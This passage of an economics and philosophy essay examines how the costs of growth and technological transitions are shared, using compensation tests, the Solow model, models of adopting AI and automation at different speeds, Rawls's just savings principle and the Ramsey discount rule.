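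Cowen accepts that someone who cares only about happiness has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. His case depends on valuing other things too, such as creativity, discovery and tolerance, which he thinks wealth encourages. In Cato Unbound, the sociologist Joshua Kim doubted that this settles real choices. He calculated that even slow growth would raise American income per person from about $60,000 to $90,000 by 2050, and asked why he should support policies that would make his grandchildren richer still. He would give up some growth to pay for better community colleges. Cowen answered that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim thinks.

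### What a very large future could excuse

If future people's wellbeing counts as much as present people's and there are enough of them, a small improvement for each could outweigh almost any harm to people now. Raising growth from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent would make income about 1 per cent higher after a century and 10 per cent higher after a thousand years. Cowen's rough forecast is that the Earth will support an average of 10 billion people for centuries. The ruin of every hand-loom weaver in Britain, or even much worse harm, would be small compared with the gains to that many people.

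Cowen's main reply is that rights rule out the worst of these losses. He would not torture innocent people to make the future richer, but he says little about which rights people have and calls the idea a placeholder. A ban on violence would not have helped the weavers, who lost their living because other people sold cheaper cloth. Cowen said on Conversations with Tyler that people might also have a right to help when they would otherwise die, but he left the question open. If people have that right, governments owed the poorest weavers enough to live on, and some of the losses that growth seems to excuse would count as violations of rights.

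His second reply is that growth rarely demands extreme sacrifice. People mostly raise it by working, saving, keeping good institutions and looking after their families, which ordinary morality already recommends. But he also concludes that rich countries should spend much less on the old and much more on the young, which would hurt many living people. According to Callard, the book supports this by suggesting that we should value lives closer to the cost of replacing them, just as we would refuse to spend $1 million repairing a house that we could rebuild for $500,000. She objects that one house can replace another but one person cannot. Cowen answers that if lives cannot be compared at all, nobody can rank one policy above another. Callard thinks a society can instead ask how much care it owes each person, much as she decides how much help to give each student without ranking them.

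The entrepreneur Eli Dourado asked in the same symposium how much risk Cowen would accept for growth. He imagined a gamble with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilisation, which on average would raise wealth by half. Cowen said he would refuse even a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything in the galaxy against a 49 per cent chance of losing it, because he gives extra weight to the harm of extinction. He did not say how much, and acknowledged that the book does not resolve cases where growth and safety conflict.

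## The opportunity costs of a transition

Cowen compares a society that grows quickly with one that grows slowly, but a government considering a particular reform usually has more than two options. It can often reach much the same future by several routes, some of which cost living people far less than others. The compensation test compares one change with one baseline, so a change can pass even though a better one was available.

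### Three paths

Suppose that a society can stand still, change quickly or change gradually, and that one unit of goods now is worth two units later. The last column of the table shows half of the later gain minus the present loss.

| Path | Now | Later | Gain over standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 100 | 100 | – |
| Fast change | 80 | 200 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Gradual change | 95 | 190 | 45 − 5 = 40 |

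The fast change passes the compensation test by 30. Later people could make up the present loss of 20 by giving up 40 of their extra 100, and would keep 60. An economist whom the government asked only about the fast change might well recommend it. Under the gradual change, later people would give up only 10 to make up a present loss of 5, and would keep 80. With full compensation, present people have 100 under either plan, while later people have 160 under the fast one and 180 under the gradual one. Choosing the fast change means giving up the gradual one, which would leave society 10 better off.

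The gradual path stays ahead of the fast one at any positive discount rate, because the fast path gives 15 fewer units now and only 10 more later. The fast path is worthwhile only for someone who values later units more than present ones. But slower is not always better, since a very cautious path that gave 99 now and 120 later would pass the test by only 9.

### The price of progress and the price of speed

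Under the fast change, present people lose 20 and later people gain 100 compared with no change. Compared with the gradual change, present people lose 15 more and later people gain 10 more. The extra speed therefore accounts for three-quarters of the present loss but only a tenth of the later gain. People who describe the hand-loom weavers' losses as the price of progress are comparing Britain with the power loom to Britain without it. If a slower spread of the loom would have made Britain almost as rich, most of those losses were due to how fast it spread.

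The gradual path also looks like a sacrifice if we take the fast path as the baseline. It gives present people 15 and takes 10 from later people, who might complain that their ancestors held back progress for their own comfort.

As in the weavers' case, the right baseline is what would happen without the change, which may differ from the present. Suppose other countries are changing quickly, and a society that stood still would lose its export markets and have 100 now but only 60 later. The fast change then passes the test by 50 and the gradual one by 60. Both gains are larger than before only because the baseline is lower, and the gradual change is still 10 ahead. If an economist measures every path against the same baseline and relative prices stay fixed, the baseline affects the size of each gain but not the ranking.

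In an opinion piece, Bauer and Wagner call the spread of AI and the move to clean energy "all but inevitable", and conclude that governments should guide these changes instead of standing in their way. If they are right, a managed transition should be compared with an unmanaged one, not with no transition. But the speed of a transition may still be open to choice, and much of the harm that worries them, such as the displacement of workers, probably depends on it.

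### Saving more in the Solow model

Economists often compare the state of an economy before a change with its state long afterwards. The growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956 shows how much this can hide. In the model, people invest a fixed share s of what they produce. Let k be capital per worker and y output per worker, both measured after allowing for steady growth in productivity. If capital earns a third of national income, then y = k^(1/3). Capital wears out, and a growing and more productive workforce needs more of it, so keeping k constant takes an investment of d × k each year. In the long run, saving exactly covers this:

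s × k^(1/3) = d × k

It follows that long-run output is √(s/d) and long-run consumption is (1 − s) × √(s/d).

If the saving rate rises from 20 per cent to one third, long-run output is √(5/3), or 1.291, times what it would have been, while the share that people consume falls from 0.8 to 0.667. Long-run consumption is therefore about 7.6 per cent higher (1.291 × 0.667 / 0.8 = 1.076). On the first day, however, capital and output are unchanged, so consumption falls from 80 to 66.7 out of every 100 units of output, a drop of about 16.7 per cent.

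One third is also the saving rate that gives the highest long-run consumption. Raising s shrinks the factor (1 − s) and increases √s, and the two effects balance when 1 − s = 2s. Edmund Phelps named this the golden rule in 1961. People would choose this rate if every generation had to save the same share. In this model it equals capital's share of income.

The table shows the years in between, assuming d is 8 per cent a year (5 per cent for wear, 1 per cent for population growth and 2 per cent for productivity growth).

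| Years after the change | Consumption, compared with no change in saving |
|---|---|
| 0 | −16.7% |
| 5 | −10.4% |
| 10 | −5.9% |
| 20 | −0.1% |
| 50 | +6.1% |
| Long run | +7.6% |

Because productivity keeps rising, people regain their old level of consumption after about five years. At that point they still consume about a tenth less than they would have without the change, a loss that a comparison only with the past would miss. Consumption takes about twenty years to catch up with that baseline, and anyone who dies sooner loses throughout. Adding up the gains and losses in total consumption, I find that the extra saving passes the compensation test only at discount rates below about 5.6 per cent a year.

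A society that saves 40 per cent of its income can cut its saving rate to the golden-rule level of one third and consume 11 per cent more at once and 1.4 per cent more in the long run, so everybody gains. A society that saves less than one third can reach the same long-run consumption only if some people consume less during the transition. A comparison of Britain in 1780 with Britain in 1900 also leaves out the transition, including Engels' pause, the decades in which output per worker grew much faster than wages.

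### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

In the Solow model, the effects of extra saving are known. The speed of adoption also matters when a new technology may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one.

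In the version they use for illustration, society should switch a sector to the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss:

N − O > p × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g₁)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology. p is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly chance of disaster if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value of being stuck, in which case the sector loses its old output and suffers damage of δ times its new output. ρ is the discount rate, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

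Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 per cent, growth under the old technology at 2 per cent, λ at 5 per cent and η at one half. The two technologies start out equally productive, p starts at 20 per cent, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs, p falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Solving the condition with these figures gives the following dates.

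| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous sector switches | after about 18 years | after about 9 years |
| Most dangerous sector switches | after about 43 years | after about 59 years |

Faster growth brings forward the first switch, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, but it delays the last switch by about sixteen years. A technology that grows faster does more damage in a sector that cannot abandon it, and that damage keeps growing. A year's delay also loses a smaller share of the technology's value when growth is fast, because more of that value lies in the distant future. At 2.6 per cent growth, a year's output from the new technology is about 1.4 per cent of the present value of all its output. At 3.8 per cent, it is only about 0.2 per cent. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level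 of adoption falls towards zero.

The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the output that the new technology produces. Faster growth then calls for more adoption, though it should still be gradual. The result also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying it in a few sectors might make sense.

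They wrote with generative AI in mind. They took the extra growth from a forecast of what AI and other automation might add to the American economy, and set the probability of disaster at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. These inputs are guesses, so the dates in the table are better read as illustrations of the reasoning than as predictions. The conclusion about firms depends less on them. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and a tax on its use could correct this. A government that cannot set a different tax for each sector could ban its use in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

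### Workers who cannot borrow

A technology that harms nobody directly can still spread too quickly for the workers it displaces. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, model workers who take time to find a new occupation, lose 18 per cent of their productivity when they move and cannot borrow against their later earnings. Their income falls when firms automate, then partly recovers as they change jobs. Firms use the market interest rate to weigh present against future income when they decide how much to automate. They do not take into account that a displaced worker who can barely pay the rent this year would give up much more future income than that rate implies for a little extra money now.

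Beraja and Zorzi matched the model to American wages since 1980 and calculated the best tax on investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to nearly 7 per cent over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. It slows automation, which takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Even with weights chosen to give the government no reason to redistribute income, the tax raises total welfare by the equivalent of 0.20 per cent more consumption.

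That total combines gains and losses. Workers whose occupations are automated gain 0.80 per cent, other workers lose 0.19 per cent, and people who start work later lose 0.08 per cent. A government could help the displaced workers just as much by topping up their wages, but this would cost about $19,000 per worker, or about $1.1 trillion in all. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for its programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Where compensation is this limited, the speed of the change may be one of the few things a government can adjust.

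Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, argue for temporary taxes on different grounds. In their model, the government cares about distribution but cannot identify displaced workers well enough to pay them directly. From wage data, they estimate that only 2.7 per cent of American workers in routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year, so half were still in those jobs after about 25 years. The best tax on the machines that replaced them would have been 7.5 to 10 per cent between 1985 and 1995, and in the version where it falls quickest, it would have reached 1 per cent by 2020. These workers lost the equivalent of 1 to 3 per cent of their welfare, but under the tax they would have lost nothing and might have gained up to 1 per cent.

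For Chinese imports, Lehr and Restrepo recommend a tax of 5 to 10 per cent between 1991 and 2000, but the tax does less good. The affected workers, 1.6 per cent of the workforce, lose 9.5 to 12 per cent without it and almost 9 per cent with it. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent in two years after 1990. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place in 2000. They estimate that about 3 per cent of the affected workers could move each year, whereas such a fast cut would have been right only if 20 per cent could.

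Lehr and Restrepo find that faster progress always helps when the best taxes are in place, because the government can still slow down the use of a new machine. Suppose a worker can make a roll of cloth for 100, one machine for 95 and a better machine for 50. A 10 per cent tax on machines raises the first machine's cost to 104.5, so nobody uses it, and society loses only 5 on each roll. Firms still use the better machine and pay 5 in tax, which the government can spend on displaced workers. If nobody had invented the better machine, society would lose 50 on each roll and the government would collect nothing. In their estimates for automation and for Chinese imports, slower progress brings no gain even without a tax.

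### A queue for retraining

Like the three-path example, *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two transitions that differ in speed but reach the same end state. In both, AI eventually automates 35 per cent of work, and firms have already automated a tenth of that share when the model begins. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path. Displaced workers have to retrain, and the economy can return only a limited number to work each year. In the main case this limit is about 2.6 per cent of the workforce, the same as the slow path's peak rate of displacement.

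If AI is adopted quickly, the queue of displaced workers grows, each worker waits longer, and more of them give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 per cent to 26 per cent. To make up for these losses, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2 per cent by the time adoption is complete, or by 12 per cent if the time of people who have left work counts for nothing. Levy Yeyati gives displaced workers no extra weight for being poor or unlucky, so this is close to a compensation test of fast adoption against slow adoption.

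Levy Yeyati considers productivity gains of 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 per cent, based on outside estimates, and only the highest justifies the faster transition on the measure that values free time. Doubling the number of people the economy can retrain would lower the necessary gain to 3.4 per cent, so 4.1 per cent would also be enough. More training places might therefore do as much good as slower adoption, an option that is missed if only the two speeds are compared.

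In *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati finds that older workers complete retraining less often and give up more often, so a government should adopt faster when the displaced workers are young.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Workers who leave the labour force permanently will not be available if the technology disappoints, and a sector that depends on a harmful technology may be unable to abandon it. When a step is irreversible and people expect to learn more, waiting has value, but the compensation test counts that value only if the economist includes waiting as an option. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about the choice between developing and preserving a natural area.

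Suppose a project costs 20 now and is equally likely to bring later people a gain of 240 or a loss of 40. The average is a gain of 100, as with the fast change, and the project passes by 30. If society waits until it knows which case it is in, it can drop a bad project, but a good one that starts late brings only 150. Waiting is then worth half of 150, or 75 later units, which equal 37.5 now. So if the project is irreversible, society should wait, even though the project passes today. If society could instead start now and cancel a bad project at no cost, starting now would be worth 40, and it should not wait.

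Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who faces this choice with a better-informed firm. People can learn about a technology by using it more widely or by letting time pass. Wider use cannot be reversed, but waiting delays the gains. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the benefits or bears less of the harm.

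Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case for the regulator than one that caps how far the firm may expand by each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap. This works because whatever persuades such a firm to hold back would also persuade a more cautious society. If the technology can take only a limited number of sizes, the cap is also the only rule, among those with this guarantee, that a regulator would have reason to keep to later. The theorem does not determine how high the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it.

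Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe a case in which the losses from waiting might have outweighed the value of what people learned by it. In 2023 many public figures signed a letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments until people could be confident about the effects. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that this "seems premature" in hindsight, because the more powerful systems built since then had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. But a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking, and little in their own model supports judging a decision by information that nobody had at the time.

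### Ranking every option

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that the three-path objection applies to careless use of the test. A full analysis would rank all three paths, and the gradual one would come first. The 2003 Circular A-4 already calls for agencies to consider a stricter and a more lenient version of the rule they prefer. An economist can also test each step separately. Moving from no change to gradual change passes by 40, and moving from gradual to fast change fails by 10.

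I think this reply is right about the arithmetic, but somebody still has to think of the gradual path and list it as an option. Officials who want a project have little reason to include a rival that would beat it, and a private inventor does not draw up a list. Thousands of mill owners, deciding separately, set the pace at which the power loom spread, so no official in 1815 had to choose between a fast and a slow spread. The ranking can also become unstable when relative prices differ greatly between paths, because each of two paths can then rank above the other (Scitovsky's reversal).

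The other reply is that delay has opportunity costs too. In the example, standing still gives up a gain of 40, more than the fast change gives up by being too fast. Delay also harms people nobody can name, such as those in Cowen's example who die for lack of a medicine. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, people who start work later pay for part of the protection that displaced workers receive.

A gradual plan may also stall, because the people it protects have time to organise and a temporary tax can become permanent. If the gradual change stopped halfway and gave 95 now and 140 later, it would pass the compensation test by only 15. The fast change would then be better if the chance of stalling were above 40 per cent.

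## How burdens are shared between generations

A gradual transition costs living people less than a fast one, but they still give something up for people who will probably be richer. This troubled philosophers long before economists measured growth. Kant wrote in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that it was strange for earlier generations to carry on their "toilsome labor only for the sake of the later", laying the foundations of a building that only the last generation will live in. He suggested that nature's aim was for people to work their way up and become worthy of living well, not for them to live well. The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen saw a chronological unfairness in human development, because later people profit from the work of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices.

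The philosopher John Rawls discussed both men in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and thought their unease natural but misplaced. He argued that earlier people can help later ones while later people can do nothing in return, and that this cannot be unjust because no one can change it, though a society's way of dealing with it can be. His premise is too strong, since a government can borrow from the young to pay the old and leave later people to bear the cost. But governments seldom do this for people harmed by progress, so we still need to know how much a generation should give up.

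### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it or which generation they belong to. Without the veil, living people would have no selfish reason to save for people who can neither repay nor threaten them. *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (Broome, 1992) reports the philosopher Brian Barry's objection that Rawls started from the idea that rules of justice benefit everyone who accepts them, but a generation gains nothing by saving for its successors.

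People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would agree on a rate of saving for each stage of a society's development, low for poor generations, who find saving hard, and higher for richer ones. According to Paden's *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, each generation owes its successors enough capital to establish and preserve just institutions. Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* adds that once those institutions are secure, justice requires only that people maintain their material base, and any further saving is optional. Cowen's case for growth sets no such limit.

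Rawls gave no figures for any stage, and admitted that the problem "subjects ethical theory to severe if not impossible tests" (quoted in Picchio 2024, *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*). He was surer that utilitarianism was the wrong approach. It adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the total may be highest if poor generations make heavy sacrifices for much richer successors. Rawls rejected this kind of balancing even among people alive at the same time, and thought it harder still to justify between generations.

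Rawls's difference principle, his rule for a single society, arranges inequalities so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. Applied across generations, it leads to too little saving. In a growing economy the worst-off generation is the first, and it does best if it saves nothing, so growth would never begin. Broome points out that Rawls could not accept this, and so allowed a small loss to the first generation for the sake of later ones. Barry proposed that every generation should have the same productive capacity. Broome finds this too rigid because it forbids even a small loss to one generation for a great gain to another.

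Rawls later changed his argument, proposing that people behind the veil should choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Critics objected that this ignores the first generation, which has to save even though nobody saved for it. Picchio thinks the objection disappears once we spell out how people behind the veil would reason.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists who want a number usually start from a rule named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. It gives the discount rate at which a pound for later people is worth as much, in terms of wellbeing, as a pound for us. It uses three quantities:

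- g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how quickly marginal utility falls as people grow richer. If consumption rises by 1 per cent, marginal utility falls by about η per cent, so we can write marginal utility as c^(−η), where c is consumption.
- δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which society discounts later people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. Economists call it the rate of pure time preference.

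After t years, people consume (1 + g)ᵗ times as much as we do, so an extra pound adds 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) times as much to their wellbeing as to ours. Discounting that wellbeing at δ divides it by a further (1 + δ)ᵗ. The later pound is therefore worth, in today's pounds:

1 / [(1 + δ)ᵗ × (1 + g)^(ηt)]

Discounting at a single rate r would make it worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ. The two are equal when 1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η. When the rates are only a few per cent a year, this is almost the same as:

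r = δ + ηg

The project that costs 100 now and pays 1,000 in a century can pass or fail depending on η. If growth is 2 per cent and δ is zero, people in a century will be about 7.2 times as rich as we are. An η of 1 gives the logarithmic formula again, so the 1,000 counts for 138 and the project passes by 38. If η is 2, each pound of theirs counts for 1/52 of ours, so the 1,000 counts for 19 and the project fails by 81. The project breaks even when η is about 1.16.

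An η of 1 means that equal percentage changes in consumption matter equally. Someone who consumes £10,000 a year and pays £100 loses 1 per cent. A successor who consumes £72,400 and receives £1,000 gains 1.4 per cent, so the gain counts for more. An η of 2 gives much more weight to the poorer person. Someone might choose it because they think extra money does very little for the rich, or because they think a given gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to a worse-off person, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

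Growth figures may also understate how much goods have improved. Kaplow (2007), in *Discounting Dollars, Discounting Lives*, notes that this has two opposite effects. If each later pound buys twice as much as measured, the project's 1,000 is worth 2,000, but later people are also twice as rich as measured. With an η of 1 the effects cancel and the project's value stays at 138. With an η of 2 it falls from 19 to about 10.

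### From the poorer to the richer

These calculations support the common objection that paying for progress now takes from poorer people to give to richer ones. Someone who would refuse to tax shop assistants for the benefit of surgeons has the same reason to refuse a sacrifice for successors seven times as rich. But the objection depends on who pays and who gains. The table applies the Ramsey weights, with δ at zero, to four versions of the project. In each version, people alive now pay, and the project passes if the later 1,000 is worth more than 100 to them.

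| Who pays and who gains | Value if η = 1 | Value if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average people pay, and later people are 7.2 times as rich | 138 | 19 |
| People with a third of average consumption pay, and later people are 7.2 times as rich as the average | 46 | 2 |
| People with ten times average consumption pay, and later people are 7.2 times as rich as the average | 1,380 | 1,905 |
| Average people pay, and consumption falls by 0.5 per cent a year | 1,651 | 2,725 |

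In the last two rows the payers are richer than the people who gain, so a higher η strengthens the case for the project. Broome observed in 1992 that Rawls wrote when growth seemed endless, so concern for equality seemed to imply that living people should save nothing. If growth stops, the same concern implies that they should live more modestly. A carbon emissions policy that rich countries pay for could also belong in the third row, because some of the poorest people of 2126 may still be poorer than a prosperous European is today.

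Broome finds an inconsistency in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Analysts discount goods that go to later people partly because those people will be richer, but they usually count a pound the same for rich and poor people alive at the same time. If they used the same η for both comparisons, many projects whose costs fall on rich people would look better, and many whose costs fall on poor people, such as the hand-loom weavers, would look worse.

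### Whether later wellbeing counts for less

So far δ has been zero. With an η of 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the project fails once δ rises above about 0.3 per cent a year. Ramsey thought δ should be zero. He called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent in his climate review, to allow for the small chance each year that humanity dies out and nobody receives the benefit. At that rate the project still passes, and the 1,000 is worth 125 today.

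Broome also starts from impartiality and puts the burden of proof on people who would depart from it. Kenneth Arrow challenged this starting point by comparing generations to families. Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and Arrow thought a generation may likewise care more about itself and its near successors than about remote ones. Parfit accepted that special ties might justify some discounting, but not of serious harms. For example, he thought a government may not move a nuclear test to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills several foreigners instead of several of its own citizens.

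Broome has a different reply to Arrow. Suppose a government gives half weight to people who are not yet born. In 2020 it can provide 10 units of wellbeing for living people or 15 for people who will be born in 2022. It counts the 15 as 7.5, so it chooses the 10. By 2023 the younger people are alive, so their 15 count in full, and the government judges that it chose wrongly, as it could have predicted in 2020. Broome thinks no rational government could plan like this.

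A government could avoid the problem by applying one constant rate to all of history, but then past people would count for more than living ones. Shakespeare seems to have thought that lasting fame greatly benefits a writer, and Broome argues that if he was right, we can still benefit him by spreading his work. At a δ of 1 per cent, a benefit to Shakespeare would count for about 60 times as much as an equal benefit to someone alive now, which few people would accept.

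The other main argument for discounting concerns saving. In a society that saves the ideal amount, the Ramsey rate equals the return on capital. If capital earned more, Kaplow explains, people could raise total wellbeing by saving more, which would lower the return and raise the Ramsey rate until the two were equal. Suppose for simplicity that capital always earns 4 per cent and provides all income, so a country with capital of 100 has an income of 4. The Ramsey rule then implies that consumption should grow at (4 − δ)/η per cent a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate, so the country has to save (4 − δ)/η out of every 4 it earns.

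| Share of income to save | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | everything | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| δ = 1% | 75% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| δ = 2% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% |

With δ at zero and η at 1.5, every generation would have to live on a third of its income. If η were 1, people would put off consumption for ever. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in the 1960s that there may be no best plan when every generation in an endless future has equal weight. Arrow concluded that no morality can demand so much saving of anyone, and accepted a positive δ partly to avoid that demand.

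Parfit replied that if a sacrifice is too great, we should forbid it directly by setting a minimum below which no generation may fall. A positive δ is a poor substitute, because it protects people only according to when they live. In the table, a δ of 2 per cent and an η of 1.5 bring saving down to a third, but the wellbeing of people a century away then counts for only 14 per cent as much as ours. Broome suggests giving more priority to worse-off people instead, which amounts to a higher η. With δ at zero, an η of 3 also brings saving down to a third, but it would imply enormous transfers from the rich to the poor today.

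The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that capital earns 4 per cent however much of it people build up. In the Solow model, extra capital adds less and less to output, and nobody gains from a permanent saving rate above a third. The demands of impartiality may still be heavy, but these extreme saving rates result in large part from assuming a constant return.

### What a low rate implies for the old

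A low discount rate can also reduce the weight given to today's old people relative to the young. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, compares the 1.5 per cent that Stern suggested with the 6 per cent that William Nordhaus based on the return to capital. Suppose that society discounts at 1.5 per cent and savings earn 6 per cent. Giving $100 to an 80-year-old today is then as good as giving $244 to an 80-year-old sixty years from now. That person is 20 today and could save $7.40 to have $244 at 80. If society respects people's own choices about when to consume, giving the 20-year-old $7.40 now is therefore as good as giving today's 80-year-old $100. Eden uses an approximation and gets $6.

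At a social discount rate of 6 per cent, a loss to an 80-year-old would count as much as the same loss to a 20-year-old. At 1.5 per cent, it counts for about 7 per cent as much, so a project's losses look small if they fall on pensioners.

In a fuller model, Eden assumes that people discount their own later wellbeing at 4 per cent a year, that η is 1 and that society gives every generation equal weight. In the best arrangement, 80-year-olds consume a tenth as much as 20-year-olds. Impatient people prefer to consume early, so everyone gains by their own standards except those who are already old when the arrangement begins. Eden then added climate damage to the model and compared this arrangement with one that discounts later generations at 4 per cent. Equal weights left every age group better off, but only after about 800 years.

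This result requires people of the same age to be alike, so it need not hold in cases like Buhai's, where they differ. Eden describes several possible responses. Society could accept a preference for the young, discount later generations, or overrule people's choices about their own saving. It could also stop applying a single objective to every decision. Overruling people may be the least drastic option, since many governments already push workers to save for retirement.

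### Choosing projects first and sharing burdens separately

Kaplow thinks that economists should keep most of this dispute out of the choice of projects. He treats how much one generation should leave to the next as a question of justice, and which projects should make up that legacy as a question of efficiency. He imagines the whole legacy as a fund of fixed size, managed by a guardian for later people. The guardian would pick whatever benefits them most, whether machines, schools or clean air, judging each option against the market return. On this view, living people owe their successors a certain total rather than any particular project, and clean air may be a cheap way to provide part of it.

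He then shows how a government could carry out a reform without changing the balance between generations or income groups. If people at some income level gain $100 from the reform, the government raises their taxes by $100, and if they lose $50, it cuts their taxes by $50. This leaves everyone as well off as before, and in the simplest case nobody has a reason to work more or less. The government has money left over only if the reform's benefits exceed its costs when both are discounted at the market return, and it can share that money so that everyone gains. Like Samida and Weisbach, he would reject a project whose only advantage is that it moves money to a poorer generation, since the government could move the money directly.

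Few reforms come with such taxes. Kaplow treats a reform without them as a balanced reform combined with a pure transfer. Suppose capital earns 2 per cent and a loan compensates the people who pay for the project. Later people repay 724 and keep 276. Removing the loan takes 100 from living people and gives later people 724. With δ at zero and an η of 1, the 724 counts for 100, so this transfer leaves total welfare unchanged. With an η of 2 it counts for about 14, so the transfer loses 86, far more than the 5 gained from the balanced project. Someone who accepts an η of 2 should therefore support the project with the loan and oppose it without one.

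Kaplow suspects that the balance between generations often returns without a deliberate plan. He conjectures that politics settles how much a society leaves to its successors, so a costly project for their benefit may lead it to borrow more elsewhere. Families may adjust too. The economist Robert Barro argued that parents who plan to leave money to their children will leave less if the government does more for those children. Kaplow grants that many people have no children or leave them nothing.

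The argument works best for large groups and long periods. Kaplow's tax changes depend on income, so they compensate people at each income level only on average, which is the problem Sallee found with the petrol tax. Kaplow thinks this matters little, because the unequal treatment is among people of the same generation and income. But the hand-loom weavers' losses were largely of this kind. A tax cut for everyone on a weaver's income in 1820 would have given as much to a farm labourer, who had lost nothing to the power loom. Kaplow mentions that taxes could also vary by region, which would have helped in the weaving towns.

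### Consent and concentrated losses

The Ramsey rule treats each generation as if it shared its costs evenly. When a few people bear the whole cost, each pound they lose matters more than the one before. If η is 1, a loss that halves someone's income counts for 1.4 times as much as the same sum taken in small amounts from many people with the same starting income. If η is 2, it counts for twice as much. With η at 1, the project that costs 100 passes by 38 when everyone pays a little. If the 100 comes from people whose incomes it halves, the cost counts for 139 and the project just fails. If it takes nine-tenths of their incomes, the cost counts for 256.

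These weights still allow a large enough later gain to outweigh any loss that leaves people with some income. Parfit's minimum would not allow this if it applied to individuals as well as to whole generations. Rawls's theory also protects people within a generation. Kant International (2011), a philosophy blog, explains that a society first meets its duty to save and then applies the difference principle to what remains. Even if the power loom counted as part of the saving that Britain owed later generations, this would not have justified putting the cost on some of its poorest workers.

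People facing McCloskey's choice behind the veil might well pick the society that allows innovation, but they would probably also ask for insurance in case they turned out to be weavers. Insurance would cost each of them little, since weavers were a small part of the population. An argument from imagined consent therefore supports allowing the loom with some compensation for weavers, and is much weaker without it.

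Future people cannot consent to what we do, but this matters less when they gain. The losers alive now can say whether they consent. A vote would not show that they do, because in the town of 1,000 people the 900 winners would outvote the 100 losers. But a loser who freely accepts a sum as full payment is no worse off in their own judgement.

Requiring such agreement from everyone would give each loser a veto. Once 99 of the town's losers had settled for 60 each, the last could hold out for almost all of the remaining 3,060. Governments therefore often compel people to accept a loss in return for a price that somebody else sets. In the 1830s and 1840s, Parliament let railway companies take land from owners who refused to sell, but made the companies pay for it. No law required the mill owners to pay the weavers for the loss of their trade.
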